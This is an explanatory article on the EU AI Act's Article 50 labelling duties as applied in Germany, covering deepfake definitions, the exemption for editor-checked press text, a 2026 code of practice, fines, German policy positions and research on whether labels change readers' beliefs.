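A machine-readable watermark lets software recognise an AI image, but someone scrolling past cannot see the mark. The Act requires a visible label only for deepfakes and certain texts, so an online shop can normally publish AI-written product descriptions without one. According to Härting, an AI summary of local political news needs a label unless an editor has checked it.

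The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered image, audio or video content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would wrongly seem genuine. The Wettbewerbszentrale, a German body that acts against unfair competition, illustrates this with two AI pictures of a woman on a beach. One looks like a photograph, while the other is a comic that no one would take for a real scene. It is less clear whether the realistic picture is a deepfake if the woman does not exist. Under the Commission's guidelines, a picture is a deepfake if what it shows could plausibly exist, but Härting thinks the wording of the law suggests that the model must be real and recognisable. Until a court rules, fashion retailers that use invented models have to decide which reading to follow.

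The exception for edited press text is stronger than the one for art. A satirical montage or a feature film still needs a notice, but the makers may place it where it does not spoil the work, for instance in the credits. An edited newspaper text needs no notice. In BKM's *Neue Transparenzpflichten für KI in Deutschland* (2026), the German government's commissioner for culture and media, Wolfram Weimer, welcomed the exceptions and said he had worked within the government to make them practical. According to the press release, "journalistic contributions" are exempt if an editorial team has checked them and takes responsibility. But the Act limits this exception to text, so a newspaper must label a realistic AI picture of an invented riot even if its editors have checked it.

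A code of practice of 10 June 2026 describes how to label AI content. Images should carry an EU icon or an equivalent sign that viewers can see without clicking. Videos should show it at the start and, where possible, again at intervals, and audio should begin with a spoken notice or another audible signal. Text should carry the label at the top, near the headline. Companies may use other labels, but a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. They do not have to label anything published before 2 August 2026.

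In Germany, the Federal Network Agency can fine companies that ignore these duties. The Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, less than half the maximum for banned practices. Competitors and trade associations can also send formal warnings. Private individuals are not deployers, so the labelling duty does not apply to someone who makes a deepfake of a politician and posts it for fun, although other laws might.

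### Burchardt and the media group on labels

The Enquete Commission's media group, to which Burchardt belonged, had already addressed labelling in an interim summary of September 2020, published by the Bundestag. The group recommended consistent and uniform labelling of AI-generated texts, reasoning that the credibility of journalism depends partly on the author's name. For deepfakes, it wanted an independent institution to help newsrooms, police and companies check whether recordings were genuine. The summary gives the majority's view and does not show how Burchardt voted.

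In the 2025 white paper, Burchardt and colleagues called labelling AI-assisted texts especially important for openness towards readers. They would probably not label a spell-check, but thought that an AI-generated summary should "perhaps" carry a label even if a human had checked it. They left the details to individual newsrooms or an industry code. No comment by Burchardt on Article 50 itself has been found.

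The white paper leans towards more openness about checked AI summaries than the Act requires, since the Act exempts them once an editor takes responsibility. But the white paper recommends a voluntary practice, while the 2020 group wanted one uniform system. Newsrooms know better than a legislator which uses of AI their readers would want to hear about. However, if each newspaper sets its own policy, a missing label means little to readers who don't know that policy.

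The legal exception also relies on editors who can still find mistakes. In the energy interview, Burchardt warned that if people get used to letting ChatGPT pick out the contentious points in every document, eventually nobody will be able to do it themselves. He was talking about skills in general, but a review by an editor who has lost the habit of reading closely might satisfy the law without protecting readers.

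### Whether labels change what people believe

A label only works if people notice it. In LFK's *Transparenz-Check*, a survey for the media regulator of Baden-Württemberg, people often missed spoken notices or did not think them relevant, while written notices on text worked best by far. This is a problem for the code of practice, which relies on an audible notice at the start of audio content. The large majority of respondents still considered clear rules and labels essential.

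Noticing a label does not necessarily make people more sceptical. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 people in the United States read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants, chosen at random, that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted people's support for the policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

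The experiment used short written arguments about policy, and an argument can be good whoever wrote it. A label on a fake video might work differently, because such a video persuades people by seeming to record a real event. For text, the result weakens the idea that labels protect readers from being swayed. Labels can still show readers where a text came from, which is the reason the white paper gave for using them. Checking whether the content is true is a separate task, and the 2020 media group's proposal for an independent testing institution was closer to that than anything in Article 50.
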